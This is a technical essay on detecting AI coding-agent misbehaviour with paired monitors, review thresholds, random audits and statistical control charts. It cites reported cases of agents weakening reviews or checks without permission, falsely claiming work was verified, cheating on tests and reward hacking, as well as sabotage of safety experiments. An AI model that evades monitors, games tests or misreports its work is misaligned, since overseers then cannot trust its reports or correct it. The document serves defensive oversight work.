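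The people who review flagged tasks also make mistakes. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 auditors read records of AI safety experiments. In 12 of the 22 records, a researcher had sabotaged the experiments so that they would reach a wrong conclusion. Auditors had 90 minutes for each record, help from AI agents, and permission to rerun the code. Their AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than chance. If only 1% of experiments were sabotaged, about 1.6% of their flags would be right.

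At one of the study's thresholds, auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the benign ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Reviewers that weak would add little to the company's cross-check. At a base rate of 0.5%, one disagreement in 13 involves misbehaviour, and among the disagreements that such a reviewer judged to be misbehaviour, the share would rise only to one in eight.

Sabotage by an expert is unusually hard to detect, and noticing that an agent has rewritten a failing test takes less skill. But the company should measure how well its staff recognise misbehaviour before it treats their verdicts as correct. It could also have two people read the hardest cases. When Shenoy and colleagues took the better of two auditors' diagnoses for each act of sabotage, the average score for identifying it rose from 22% to 34%, though this gain assumes that someone can tell which diagnosis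 is better.

### How common misbehaviour is

The highest and lowest rates in the table are both plausible. Tarre reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, and none of the highest severity, over tens of millions of coding runs inside the company. That is at most one run in 10,000, and many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own simulated attacks. But the count excludes any misbehaviour the monitor missed.

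In 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, looked for misbehaviour more directly by having a language model judge 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from its own staff. It found severe "monitor evasion", where the agent weakened a review or a check without permission, in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. It found severe "overselling", where the agent gave a false or misleading account of its work, in 1.8%. Between 1.9% and 3.7% of those sessions therefore contained at least one of the two, depending on how often they occurred together. A session can include several tasks, so the rate per task may be lower.

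These percentages depend heavily on how misbehaviour is defined. Transluce counted a case as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one example, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified" although it had no way of seeing the page. Transluce counted this as overselling but not as severe, and thought a judge might reasonably decide either way. If the company counted every such exaggeration, its base rate would be higher and more of its alarms would be real, but many of those would be trivial.

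The setting also affects the rate of misbehaviour. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, counts an agent as cheating if it exploits bugs in a test or uses strategies the task forbids. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR thinks the prompts in that software can also influence the rate. Goodfire's high figures for reward hacking likewise come from benchmarks, where agents have a score to gain.

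A judge's own errors also distort low rates. The share of sessions that a judge flags, q, is πD + (1 − π)F, and solving for the base rate gives

π = (q − F) / (D − F)

Suppose a judge flags 1.9% of sessions and catches 80% of real cases. If it never raises a false alarm, the true rate of misbehaviour is 2.4%. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions, the true rate is 1.1%. If it wrongly flags 1.9% of them, there may be no misbehaviour. While refining its instructions to the judge, Transluce tried to limit false alarms by having a second model argue against each severe verdict.

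The company should write down at least two definitions, one for serious misbehaviour and one for any breach of instructions, and estimate a base rate for each. Until it has its own data, it should plan for any rate from 0.01% to 2%.

### A threshold based on costs

Suppose reading a task costs c in staff time, and catching misbehaviour avoids a loss of L. If the probability of misbehaviour is P, reading the task saves P × L on average. It is worth reading if P × L is greater than c, or

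P > c/L

If reading a task costs $25 and catching misbehaviour saves $5,000, the company should read any task with more than a 0.5% chance of misbehaviour. At a base rate of 0.1%, one in 60 typical disagreements involves misbehaviour, so they are worth reading, and the right threshold can still produce mostly false alarms. At a base rate of 0.01%, only one in 590 does, so typical disagreements are not worth reading.

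To turn this rule into a threshold on the score gap, the company needs the likelihood ratio for gaps of a particular size. The formula for odds gives the condition

likelihood ratio > c/(L − c) × (1 − π)/π

With these costs, a gap must be more than about 5 times as common in misbehaviour as in benign tasks to justify a review when the base rate is 0.1%, and more than about 50 times as common when it is 0.01%. Suppose gaps between 1.7 and 2.0 occur in 8% of staged misbehaviour and 1% of benign tasks. They are 8 times as common in misbehaviour, so the company should review these tasks at the higher base rate but not at the lower one. It should test each range of gaps separately, because the smallest gaps can be much less worth reviewing than the average suggests. At a base rate of 0.1%, 1 in 60 disagreements overall might be real misbehaviour, but only 1 in 400 of those with the smallest gaps.

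At a base rate of 2%, the rule implies that all 2,000 tasks would be worth reading, because about one in 160 would contain misbehaviour even among those that neither monitor flags. Reading the unflagged tasks would cost about $48,000 a day and save $60,000 by catching 12 misbehaving tasks. But this assumes that staff recognise misbehaviour whenever they see it. If they recognised only half of it, reading the unflagged tasks would save $30,000, which is less than it would cost.

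The costs are rough guesses, and difficult investigations can cost far more than $25 a case. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent about $400,000 on AI analysis when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, which left about 1,300 transcripts and a huge number of message fragments. That is roughly $300 per transcript.

The same calculation gives different thresholds for different responses. In August 2026, SecurityWeek described an AI company's monitoring system in which high-priority alerts page the security and research teams, who have to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a pause cost $2,000 and prevented a $5,000 loss, it would be worthwhile only when the probability of misbehaviour was above 40%, compared with 0.5% for reading a record. A strict 30-minute rule makes sense if the possible loss is much larger.

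### A threshold based on review capacity

Many companies will instead set the threshold by how many tasks their staff can read. If the limit is 20 a day, they rank the tasks by likelihood ratio and read the top 20. They don't need to estimate the base rate or the harm misbehaviour would do, and the rule catches as much misbehaviour as the monitors' scores allow for that amount of reading.

But this method always flags 20 tasks a day, whether or not they are worth reading. If 200 tasks contained misbehaviour one day, staff would still read only 20 and might not realise that anything was unusual. The company should instead set a fixed threshold that produces about 20 alarms on a normal day, and treat far more alarms than that as an emergency.

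Calculating both thresholds is useful. Suppose the base rate is 0.5%, and all 51 daily disagreements pass the cost test but staff read only the top 20. If one in 30 of the other 31 is real, reading each one would save $167 on average and cost $25. The company loses about $4,400 a day by not reading them, which is a good reason to hire another reviewer. If only 5 tasks pass the cost test, staff should spend the rest of their time on random audits, which the last part of this section explains.

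### When most alarms are false

Both calculations assume that people read the hundredth false alarm as carefully as the first, but experiments on other kinds of alarm suggest that they don't. In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton asked people to respond to alarms of varying reliability while working on another task. Most people matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. If the company's staff did the same when one alarm in 13 was real, they would investigate only 8% of alarms. If they also picked those alarms at random, they would catch one real case every three days instead of four a day.

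People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff found that many such misses were hasty responses, and that people made far fewer errors when they could correct their last answer. Reviewing an agent's record is a different task from searching an image, so the size of the effect may differ. The auditors in the sabotage study knew that about half of their records would be sabotaged, so their results probably don't reflect this effect.

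One remedy is to add staged misbehaviour to the reviewers' queue without marking it. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. If the company added 5 staged cases to the 51 daily disagreements, 9 of 56 would contain misbehaviour instead of 4 of 51. Reviewers would see misbehaviour more often, and the company would learn how many of the staged cases they catch. It has to tell reviewers the answer soon after each verdict, and leave the staged cases out when it calculates precision. It should also let reviewers change their verdicts.

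### Reviewing in stages

A company can also send fewer false alarms to people by having an automated investigator examine each disagreement first. Suppose the base rate is 0.1% and the monitors' 48 daily disagreements include 0.8 real cases. The investigator, a more capable model, rereads each task with the agent's files and the test results, and passes on 80% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. Staff then receive about three tasks a day, and one in five is real instead of one in 60.

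The likelihood ratio of this second stage is 80/5, or 16, and it multiplies the odds from the first stage. The company has to measure this ratio on cases that have already passed the first stage, because tasks that look alarming to the reviewer may also look alarming to the investigator. If the investigator forwarded 25% of the innocent disagreements, the ratio would be only 3.2, and one in 19 of the tasks it forwarded would be real misbehaviour.

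Every stage also loses some real cases. The first stage in this example flags 40% of misbehaving tasks as disagreements, and the second reduces that to 32%. Three further stages that each kept 90% would reduce it to 23%. The company should therefore set the early stages to let through many false alarms and leave the strict decisions to the later, more careful stages.

How the stages are arranged can matter more than which components they use. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested systems that look for invented references in scientific papers. When GPT-5.1 could call a rule-based checking program as an optional tool, it caught 98.0% of the false references but also flagged 47.0% of the valid ones. When the program ran first and passed only uncertain references to GPT-5.1, the combined system caught 97.4% and flagged 3.9%. The researchers developed the program alongside the test,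 so they treat the second result as an upper bound on performance. Even at those rates, if 1% of references were false, only about one flag in five would be correct.

In the layered system that OpenAI described in October 2026, probes and a model-based reviewer are followed by an investigative agent, then an automated investigation, and finally a response by people. A case that the first layer does not flag could escape all the others, so OpenAI also reviews a random sample of activity that its monitors did not flag.

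### Estimating what both monitors miss

The number of cases that two monitors both missed can be estimated from the cases they caught, but only if they miss cases independently. The estimate is the number caught only by the first, times the number caught only by the second, divided by the number caught by both. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population, catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times.

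At a base rate of 0.5%, the agent misbehaves in 300 tasks a month. Under the earlier assumptions, both monitors catch 90 of them, each monitor catches 60 that the other misses, and neither catches the remaining 90. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 90, or 40 missed cases, which is less than half the true number because the monitors tend to miss the same cases.

A random audit avoids this assumption. Staff read a random sample of the tasks that neither monitor flagged, and the share with misbehaviour in the sample estimates the share in all unflagged work. This share is hard to estimate because it is tiny. In the example, the monitors leave 1,930 tasks unflagged each day, and 3 of them contain misbehaviour, or about one in 640.

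| Aim | Random reviews needed |
|---|---|
| Find one case on average | 640 |
| Have a 95% chance of finding at least one | 1,900 |
| Estimate the missed rate to within half its value | 10,000 |
| Estimate it to within a fifth | 62,000 |

The last two figures assume 95% confidence. An estimate based on k cases has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, so the company needs to find about 15 cases for its estimate to be accurate within 50%, and 96 for it to be accurate within 20%. At 10 reviews a day, the company would need about six months to have a 95% chance of finding even one missed case.

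Smaller audits can still rule out very high rates of missed misbehaviour. As with the baseline, finding nothing in 300 random reviews puts the upper limit at about 1% of unflagged tasks, or 19 missed tasks a day in this example. The monitors together catch 7 a day, so the audit would show only that they catch more than about a quarter of all misbehaviour. With 3,000 reviews and no findings, the limit would fall to about 2 missed tasks a day. If reviewers recognised only half of the misbehaviour they read, both limits would double.

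The company can get more from the same reviewing effort by sampling some tasks more heavily than others. For example, it might read 20 of the 200 highest-scoring unflagged tasks and 10 of the remaining 1,730. To keep the estimate unbiased, it would count each case found in the first group as 10 cases and each one in the second as 173. This works well if most missed misbehaviour scores just below the thresholds. But a single case found in the second group would dominate the estimate, so the company should still read some tasks from that group.

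Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are better suited to estimating how common misbehaviour is than to catching every case. A company could have an AI auditor read every unflagged task and correct the result with the formula for π above. That works if misbehaviour affects several per cent of tasks, but not if it affects one in 640. With an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor would flag about 5.1% of tasks, almost all of them false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were really 5.1% but the company assumed 5.0%, its estimate of the missed misbehaviour would nearly double. An AI auditor can still help people choose which unflagged tasks to read first, as long as they also read some that it passes.

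## Watching the disagreement rate with control charts

The rate threshold has to catch changes that never produce a large score gap. The company needs a rule for deciding whether 58 disagreements on one day, or 54 a day for two weeks, mean that the normal rate of 47 in 2,000 tasks (2.35%) has changed. Factories have used control charts to make this kind of decision for a century.

### Ordinary variation and assignable causes

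Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced the control chart in 1924 and developed it in a 1931 book, according to SAS's *Uses of Shewhart Charts*. He divided variation into common causes, which are always present as part of the process, and assignable causes, which are unusual disruptions that someone can find and remove. *Chapter 4 Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, from an online textbook, illustrates the difference with an eleven-year-old, Patrick Nolan, who wrote down when his school bus arrived each morning for about five weeks. Traffic and the number of passengers changed the arrival time by a few minutes. Two arrivals were above the chart's upper limit, and Patrick had noted a broken door opener on one of those days and a new driver on the other.

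In a cross-check, the common causes are run noise and the ordinary daily mix of tasks. Assignable causes include an update to the reviewer or an agent that has begun to cut corners. Reacting to common causes as if they were assignable increases the variation. W. Edwards Deming, who spread Shewhart's methods, called this tampering. Suppose the company adjusted the reviewer's cut-off after each day to cancel that day's deviation from 47. Each count would then contain its own noise minus the previous day's, and the variance would double.

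A company uses a control chart in two phases. In the set-up phase (Phase I), it calculates trial limits from past data, investigates the days outside them, removes the days whose cause it has found and can prevent, and recalculates the limits. In the monitoring phase (Phase II), it plots each new day against the final limits.

A process can pass the first phase and still perform badly. The same chapter describes a maker of cardboard juice cans that inspected 30 samples of 50 cans. Two samples had too many defects, and investigators traced one to a new batch of cardboard and the other to an inexperienced temporary operator. After removing both samples, they judged the process stable, but an unacceptable 21.5% of the cans were defective. Adjusting the machine cut that to 11%, and the process was again stable, but the defect rate was still too high.

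Control limits therefore differ from performance targets, because they come from the data and describe what the process does rather than what somebody needs. If the company's staff can read only 40 disagreements a day, that is a good reason to improve the monitors, but an alarm set at 40 would go off on about five ordinary days in six. A year without alarms also does not show that the monitors are good, because they may have been missing the same misbehaviour all year.

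### A chart for 2,000 tasks a day

The standard chart for a proportion puts its limits three standard deviations from the centre:

limits = p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

With p̄ = 2.35% and n = 2,000, the standard deviation is 0.34 percentage points, or 6.8 tasks. The upper limit is 3.37% and the lower limit is 1.33%, so the chart raises an alarm at 68 or more disagreements, or at 26 or fewer.

If the days are independent and each has the same probability q of an alarm, the average run length is 1/q. While the disagreement rate stays at 2.35%, the binomial distribution gives a 0.21% chance of crossing the upper limit on any day and a 0.05% chance of crossing the lower one. The average run length is then 381 days, or 480 for the upper limit alone. Individual waits vary widely around these averages, and with both limits there is a 7.6% chance of a false alarm within the first month.

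Suppose the rate rises to 2.8%, or 56 disagreements a day. The chance of reaching the alarm threshold of 68 on a given day is 6.3%, so the alarm takes 16 days on average to go off, and one time in ten it takes more than five weeks.

The company should also chart the two directions of disagreement separately. Each direction normally has about 24 disagreements a day, with three-sigma limits of about 9 and 38. With the earlier software fault, which made the reviewer pass everything, the number of items flagged only by the reviewer would drop to zero and trigger an alarm on the first day, while the total of 40 disagreements would stay well inside its limits.

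### Charts that remember earlier days

A Shewhart chart judges each day alone, so it ignores the evidence in a week of slightly high counts. Two other charts accumulate it.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) mixes each new count x with the previous average:

z = λx + (1 − λ) × previous z

It starts at the centre, 47. A common choice is λ = 0.2, which gives the latest day a fifth of the weight. After the first few days, the limits are

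47 ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

With σ = 6.8 and L = 2.938, the limits are 40.4 and 53.6. The exact limits are narrower at the start, when the average has had less time to vary. On the first day they are 43.0 and 51.0. *A Nonparametric Adaptive EWMA Control Chart for Binary Monitoring* (Muritala, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives exact early limits for yes-or-no data from several independent streams, because the usual approximation fails in this period.

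The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the excess over a slightly raised centre and never goes below zero:

C = max(0, previous C + x − 47 − K)

K is usually half the rise that the company wants to detect quickly. For a rise of one standard deviation, K is 3.4, so only the part of a count above 50.4 adds to the sum. The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds H, which is often set at five standard deviations, or 33.9 here. A second sum detects falls in the same way.

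The table applies both rules to an invented week after the rate has risen to 2.8%.

| Day | Disagreements | EWMA (limit 53.6) | CUSUM (limit 33.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 49.2 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 49 | 49.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 61 | 51.5 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 55 | 52.2 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 57 | 53.2 | 28.0 |
| 6 | 54 | 53.3 | 31.6 |
| 7 | 60 | 54.7 | 41.2 |

Both charts raised an alarm on the seventh day, although no count came near 68. The CUSUM grew by 41.2 over the seven days, or 5.9 a day. Adding 5.9 to 50.4 gives an estimate of 56.3 for the new level.

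*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from the same textbook, gives average run lengths for these settings with normally distributed data. The second column shows what each rise would be in the running example.

| Rise in standard deviations | Disagreements a day | Shewhart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 54 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
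| 2 | 61 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 67 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The rise to 56 is 1.33 standard deviations, and both memory charts take about 7 days to detect it. (With normal data the Shewhart chart would take 21 days. It takes 16 here because binomial counts spread out as the rate rises.)

A Shewhart chart is best for a sudden, large change, such as a broken monitor. The EWMA and CUSUM are better for small, lasting changes and for slow drift, which is small before it becomes large. Choosing between the EWMA and CUSUM makes little difference at these settings. An EWMA with λ = 0.4 is a compromise that takes 12.7 days to detect a rise of one standard deviation and 1.95 days to detect a rise of three. Many users run a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart together. In the running example, the pair could raise a false alarm as often as every seven months.

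Extra rules make the Shewhart chart more sensitive, but they also cause more false alarms. For example, a rule that raises an alarm after seven days in a row on the same side of the centre will do so by chance about every 127 days. Adding similar rules to a CUSUM doesn't help. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) repeated a published comparison with corrected alarm limits and found no convincing reason to give up the standard CUSUM.

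Real data do not always match the table. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* (Arafah, 2022) found that a Shewhart-type chart with extra rules detected most changes in the infection rate sooner than an EWMA. A company with old records of known changes, such as past updates, can run both charts on them and see which detects the changes first.

After a repair, the company can start the CUSUM at H/2 instead of zero, so that it signals sooner if the repair didn't work. According to Chapter 6, this cuts the time to detect a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 days to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 days to 430.

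Machine-learning software offers the CUSUM as the Page-Hinkley test. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two formulas are equivalent but used differently. In quality control, the centre comes from set-up data, and the user chooses H to get a desired run length. In machine learning, the centre is often the average of all the data so far, including the present observation, and people say little about how much the process normally varies. A company that keeps the software's default settings won't know its false-alarm rate. It has to set K and H from its own standard deviation instead.

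### Days that vary more than the binomial allows

The formula for the limits assumes that the underlying rate is the same every day, so the count varies only by chance. Real counts vary more than that because the work changes from day to day, with more failing builds on one day and more database work on another. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion.

Suppose the underlying rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, or 5 tasks. The standard deviation of the daily count then rises from 6.8 to 8.4, and the chart raises a false alarm about every two months instead of once a year. More traffic makes this worse because the binomial part of the variation becomes small relative to the rest. At 20,000 tasks a day, limits from the same formula would produce a false alarm about one day in four.

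Laney's p′ chart corrects for this. The company converts each day's rate to a standard score, (rate − centre) / binomial standard deviation. It then averages the absolute differences between successive days' scores and divides by 1.128. The result is about 1 if the binomial model is right. In this example it is about 1.24, so the company multiplies the width of its limits by 1.24, and the upper alarm starts at 73 disagreements instead of 68.

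The wider limits delay detection. The Shewhart chart now takes about a month to detect the rise to 2.8%, up from 16 days. The CUSUM, with K and H recalculated from the larger standard deviation, takes about 9 days instead of 7.

*Closing the Fluid Gap*, a report on prescribing in a group of hospitals, follows the usual procedure. The team compared the observed variation with the binomial prediction, found significantly more, and switched to a p′ chart. But this test is weak with only a month of data. In the example above, it would detect the overdispersion only a little more than half the time. The company should use the p′ limits from the start, since they barely differ from the ordinary ones when there is no overdispersion.

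The number of tasks may vary too. If the agent does only 400 tasks on a Sunday, 15 disagreements make a rate of 3.75%. That is above the usual upper limit, but with so few tasks the limit should be 4.6%. Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, give an example from a Danish clinic for children with diabetes. The children's average blood-sugar measure seemed to jump in April 2020, the first month of lockdown, when the clinic saw far fewer patients. The jump was within the limits once the chart allowed for the smaller number of patients. Their chart needs only a count and a total for each period, and for proportions its limits matched those of Laney's chart. The researchers call their evaluation preliminary.

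### Correlated days and weekly cycles

If a large project lasts two weeks, its awkward tasks raise the disagreement count every day. Successive days then resemble each other, and the differences between them understate how much the count varies over a month. If each day's count has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, the moving-range method underestimates the standard deviation by 29%. Three-sigma limits become 2.1-sigma limits, and one ordinary day in 29 falls outside them. Correlation also affects charts that combine data from several days, because the daily deviations no longer cancel out. The same correlation of 0.5 makes the EWMA's standard deviation about 50% larger than the formula predicts.

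Plotting the disagreement rate more often does not help. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) explains that successive readings resemble each other more when a process is sampled more often, so the points on an hourly chart of disagreements would be more strongly correlated than those on a daily one.

*Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (Steiner, 2025) describes two remedies. The company can fit a model that predicts each day from the days before it and chart the prediction errors (the residuals), or it can chart the original counts with limits that allow for the correlation. Residual charts are more popular and easier to set up, but they lose information. With a correlation of 0.5, the predictions soon include half of any lasting rise, and only the other half remains in the residuals. A CUSUM of residuals would then take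 roughly two weeks, instead of one, to detect the rise to 2.8%. Residuals are also harder to interpret than a count of tasks. I would widen the limits on the original counts if the correlation is mild and use residuals only if it is strong.

Weekly cycles need separate treatment. Suppose scheduled maintenance raises the rate to 3.1% at weekends, while weekdays average 2.05%. The overall mean is still 2.35%, but the chart would raise a false alarm on about a quarter of weekend days. On weekdays it would not be sensitive enough, since a rise from 41 disagreements to 50 would look close to normal. Anhøj and colleagues warn that strongly seasonal data needs preprocessing before it suits either their chart or the older one it replaces.

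The simplest preprocessing is to compare weekdays with weekdays and weekends with weekends, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This leaves a smaller baseline for each group, because a month contains only eight or nine weekend days. The company could instead chart weekly totals. A normal week has 329 disagreements, the upper limit is 383, and a rise to 2.8% at the start of a week would take about 10 days to show. That is faster than the daily Shewhart chart, but a monitor that broke on Monday would go unnoticed until the end of the week, so the company would also need a daily chart with wide limits.

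### Short baselines

The run lengths so far assume that the company knows the true centre and standard deviation. It has to estimate them, and estimates from 30 days of data are rough. If its estimate of the standard deviation is 10% too low, the average time to a false alarm for normally distributed data falls from 370 days to 144. If the estimate is 10% too high, the average rises to 1,034 days.

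The average over many companies can therefore hide the problem. If half of them had the first error and half the second, their average run length would be 589 days, which looks better than 370. Yet their average chance of a false alarm in the first month would be 11%, compared with 8% for a company that knew the true value. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) describes this effect and recommends guaranteeing instead that a stated share of possible baselines give at least the desired run length.

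Sources differ on how much data a control chart needs. Anhøj and colleagues consider limits less reliable below 20 to 25 points, but that is a minimum for drawing a chart. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) found that estimation error changed a CUSUM's run length substantially even with 1,000 baseline observations. Counts that are usually zero are even harder to chart reliably. For one type of chart used with such counts, *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) concludes that more than 5,000 observations may be necessary before the chart performs as designed. If a small team's tasks rarely cause a disagreement, its disagreements should be charted by the month or together with those of other teams.

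The bootstrap method in the 2011 paper widens the limits to allow for a bad baseline. A program draws many artificial baselines from the real one, calculates how wide the limits would have to be for each, and chooses a width that is enough for 90% of them. In the textbook's example, with 100 baseline observations, this raises the EWMA's multiplier L from 2.938 to 3.384. The textbook calls the loss of sensitivity slight. In the running example, the EWMA's average path after the rise to 2.8% would cross the wider limit on the ninth day instead of the sixth, which is an acceptable delay for a chart that will run for a year. The company should build the artificial baselines from whole days, or from whole weeks if its days are correlated, because drawing single tasks would remove the variation it needs to measure.

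### Many charts at once

A company that charts ten kinds of work in five ways has 50 charts. If each chart raises a false alarm every 381 days on average, and the charts are independent, the company gets a false alarm every 7.6 days on average.

Stricter limits reduce these alarms, but on a Shewhart chart they greatly delay detection. To bring the 50 charts back to about one false alarm a year between them, the company would have to raise each chart's upper limit from 68 disagreements to 76 and lower its lower limit from 26 to 19. A rise to 2.8% on one chart would then take about six months to detect instead of 16 days. A CUSUM can provide the same protection with much less delay, because its time to a false alarm grows exponentially with H, while its time to detection grows only in proportion. Raising H from 5 to about 9 standard deviations makes false alarms 50 times rarer and increases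 the time to detection from 7 days to about 11. This smaller delay is the best argument for using CUSUMs when there are many charts.

Having fewer charts that can raise an alarm also helps. The company could set alarms only on the charts for the total and the two directions, and look at the other 47 only when it needs to find a cause. But a change confined to one small kind of work may take much longer to appear in the total.

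### Why repeated significance tests mislead

An analyst might test each day whether the disagreement rate differs from the baseline, instead of using a control chart, and raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05. If each test uses only that day's data, there will be a false alarm on one ordinary day in 20, on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 79%.

Repeatedly testing all the data gathered so far has a similar fault. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that an analyst who tests accumulating normally distributed data at the 5% level has a 14% chance of at least one false positive in five looks, 19% in ten and 32% in fifty. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain. Each test would be valid if the analyst had fixed the sample size in advance, but this analyst stops as soon as a result is significant. *Sequential Statistical Inference for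 Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) points out that deployed language models raise this problem constantly, because people query them repeatedly and use the outputs selectively.

Control charts avoid the problem because their designers choose the limits for a whole run of days. But the company must decide beforehand what to plot. A newer family of tests allows more freedom by treating monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

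Suppose the company bets that the rate has risen from 2.35% to 2.8%. Each day it multiplies its stake by the probability of that day's count at 2.8%, divided by the probability at 2.35%. A count of 56 turns $1 into $2.30, and a count of 47 turns it into 46 cents. If the rate has not changed, the average payoff on a $1 stake is exactly $1, so the company cannot expect to profit, however often it checks its winnings.

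The change may begin on any day, so the company adds a fresh $1 each morning and stakes everything it has:

M = (1 + previous M) × day's payoff

If nothing has changed, the expected capital grows only by the dollar added each day, so reaching $381 takes at least 381 days on average. On the seven days in the earlier table, the capital would be about $3, $3, $21, $43, $121, $196 and $932, so this test would also raise its alarm on the seventh day.

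Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use the same recursion for text and images when nobody knows beforehand what will change. Before each observation, a program uses only past data to choose a function whose value is predicted to be higher after a change. The bet's payoff depends on how far the function's value on the new observation exceeds its average over a calibration set. The program can switch functions as evidence arrives. In one version, a language model proposes the features in words, so an alarm comes with an explanation. On three real datasets, including records from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, the adaptive versions detected changes sooner than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

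This could suit a cross-check well, because the program might detect that disagreements have risen only on tasks that touch payment code, which no existing chart isolates. But the guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows, although the researchers found good control with as few as 30 cases. The program that places the bets must not have access to the calibration set. The theory also assumes independent observations, and any betting method still needs a model of ordinary variation. With the overdispersion in the earlier example, the bet on 2.8% would pay about $1.60 on average on an ordinary day, and the capital would grow even if nothing had changed.

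Betting can also help with many charts. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, including one called e-BH. Suppose each of 50 charts has a single $1 bet, with no daily additions, and the company accepts 10% false alarms. A chart that moves alone needs $500 to raise an alarm, but if five charts each reach $100 at the same time, all five raise alarms. This helps because an update to a monitor tends to move many charts at once. The drawback is that the company has to accept some false alarms. Dolin and colleagues write about predictive models in medicine, not language models, but the arithmetic is the same.

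### Drift detectors and limits for machine-learning models

Engineers who monitor machine-learning systems often use drift detectors, which compare the whole distribution of new data with a reference sample. A company could apply one to its score gaps and notice a change even if no gap crossed a threshold. In 2026 *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* compared the false alarms of five detectors under continuous monitoring:

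- The population stability index (PSI) sorts data into bins and compares the share in each.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest distance between two cumulative distributions.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages of many functions of the data at once.
- Least-squares density difference (LSDD) estimates the difference between two probability densities.
- Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new data from old.

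PSI raised frequent false alarms on small batches but was much better on batches of more than about 200 cases. KS, MMD and LSDD fluctuated at all batch sizes, though they were more reliable than PSI when data were scarce. Dividing the permitted error among the tests (a Bonferroni correction) reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real changes.

Many users treat a PSI above 0.1 as a sign of change, whatever the batch size. With ten bins, a large reference sample and no change, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n, where n is the batch size. For batches of 100 cases the average is 0.09, and about 35% of batches exceed 0.1. At 200 cases fewer than 2% do, and at 2,000 almost none. The 0.1 threshold would therefore rarely raise false alarms on the company's daily total, but it often would on a kind of work with 100 tasks a day. A company that wants to use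 PSI on small groups should calculate the threshold from its own baseline.

More recent methods track the relation between inputs and outcomes instead of the inputs alone. They normally need correct labels, which are scarce for misbehaviour. A cross-check can instead use whether the monitors disagree as the outcome, which is known for every task on the same day. The company can train a model to predict disagreement from the kind of task, its length and whether it succeeded.

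Such a model corrects for changes in the mix of work. In the earlier breakdown, the monitors disagreed on 1% of easy successes and 13% of unusual but legitimate tasks. If the number of unusual tasks rose from 100 to 200, replacing easy successes, expected disagreements would rise from 47 to 59. A plain chart would soon raise an alarm, but a chart of actual minus predicted disagreements would not. The company should still chart the number of unusual tasks, since a sudden increase may need an explanation.

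Franck and colleagues provide a CUSUM for this purpose. It tests whether predicted probabilities still match the rate at which events occur, with limits that adapt over time, and it doesn't need access to the model's internals. The user has to correct the model's probabilities before monitoring begins. In their example, an image classifier's score of 99% meant a probability of about 66%, according to their fitted correction. Charting its raw scores would have raised an alarm about overconfidence that was there before monitoring began.

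*Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) addresses the shortage of baseline data. Its chart tracks the gradient of the model's fit, meaning the direction each new case would push the model's parameters. If the relation the model learned hasn't changed, these pushes average out to about zero. An earlier version of the method set aside part of the data to calculate the limit, and for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% that part had to be much larger than 1,000 cases. Wu and Apley use the whole sample both to fit the model and to calculate the limit, by refitting the model to many resampled datasets. They found that doing this the obvious way makes the limits too narrow, so they add a correction. The method works for neural networks and regression models but not for decision trees.

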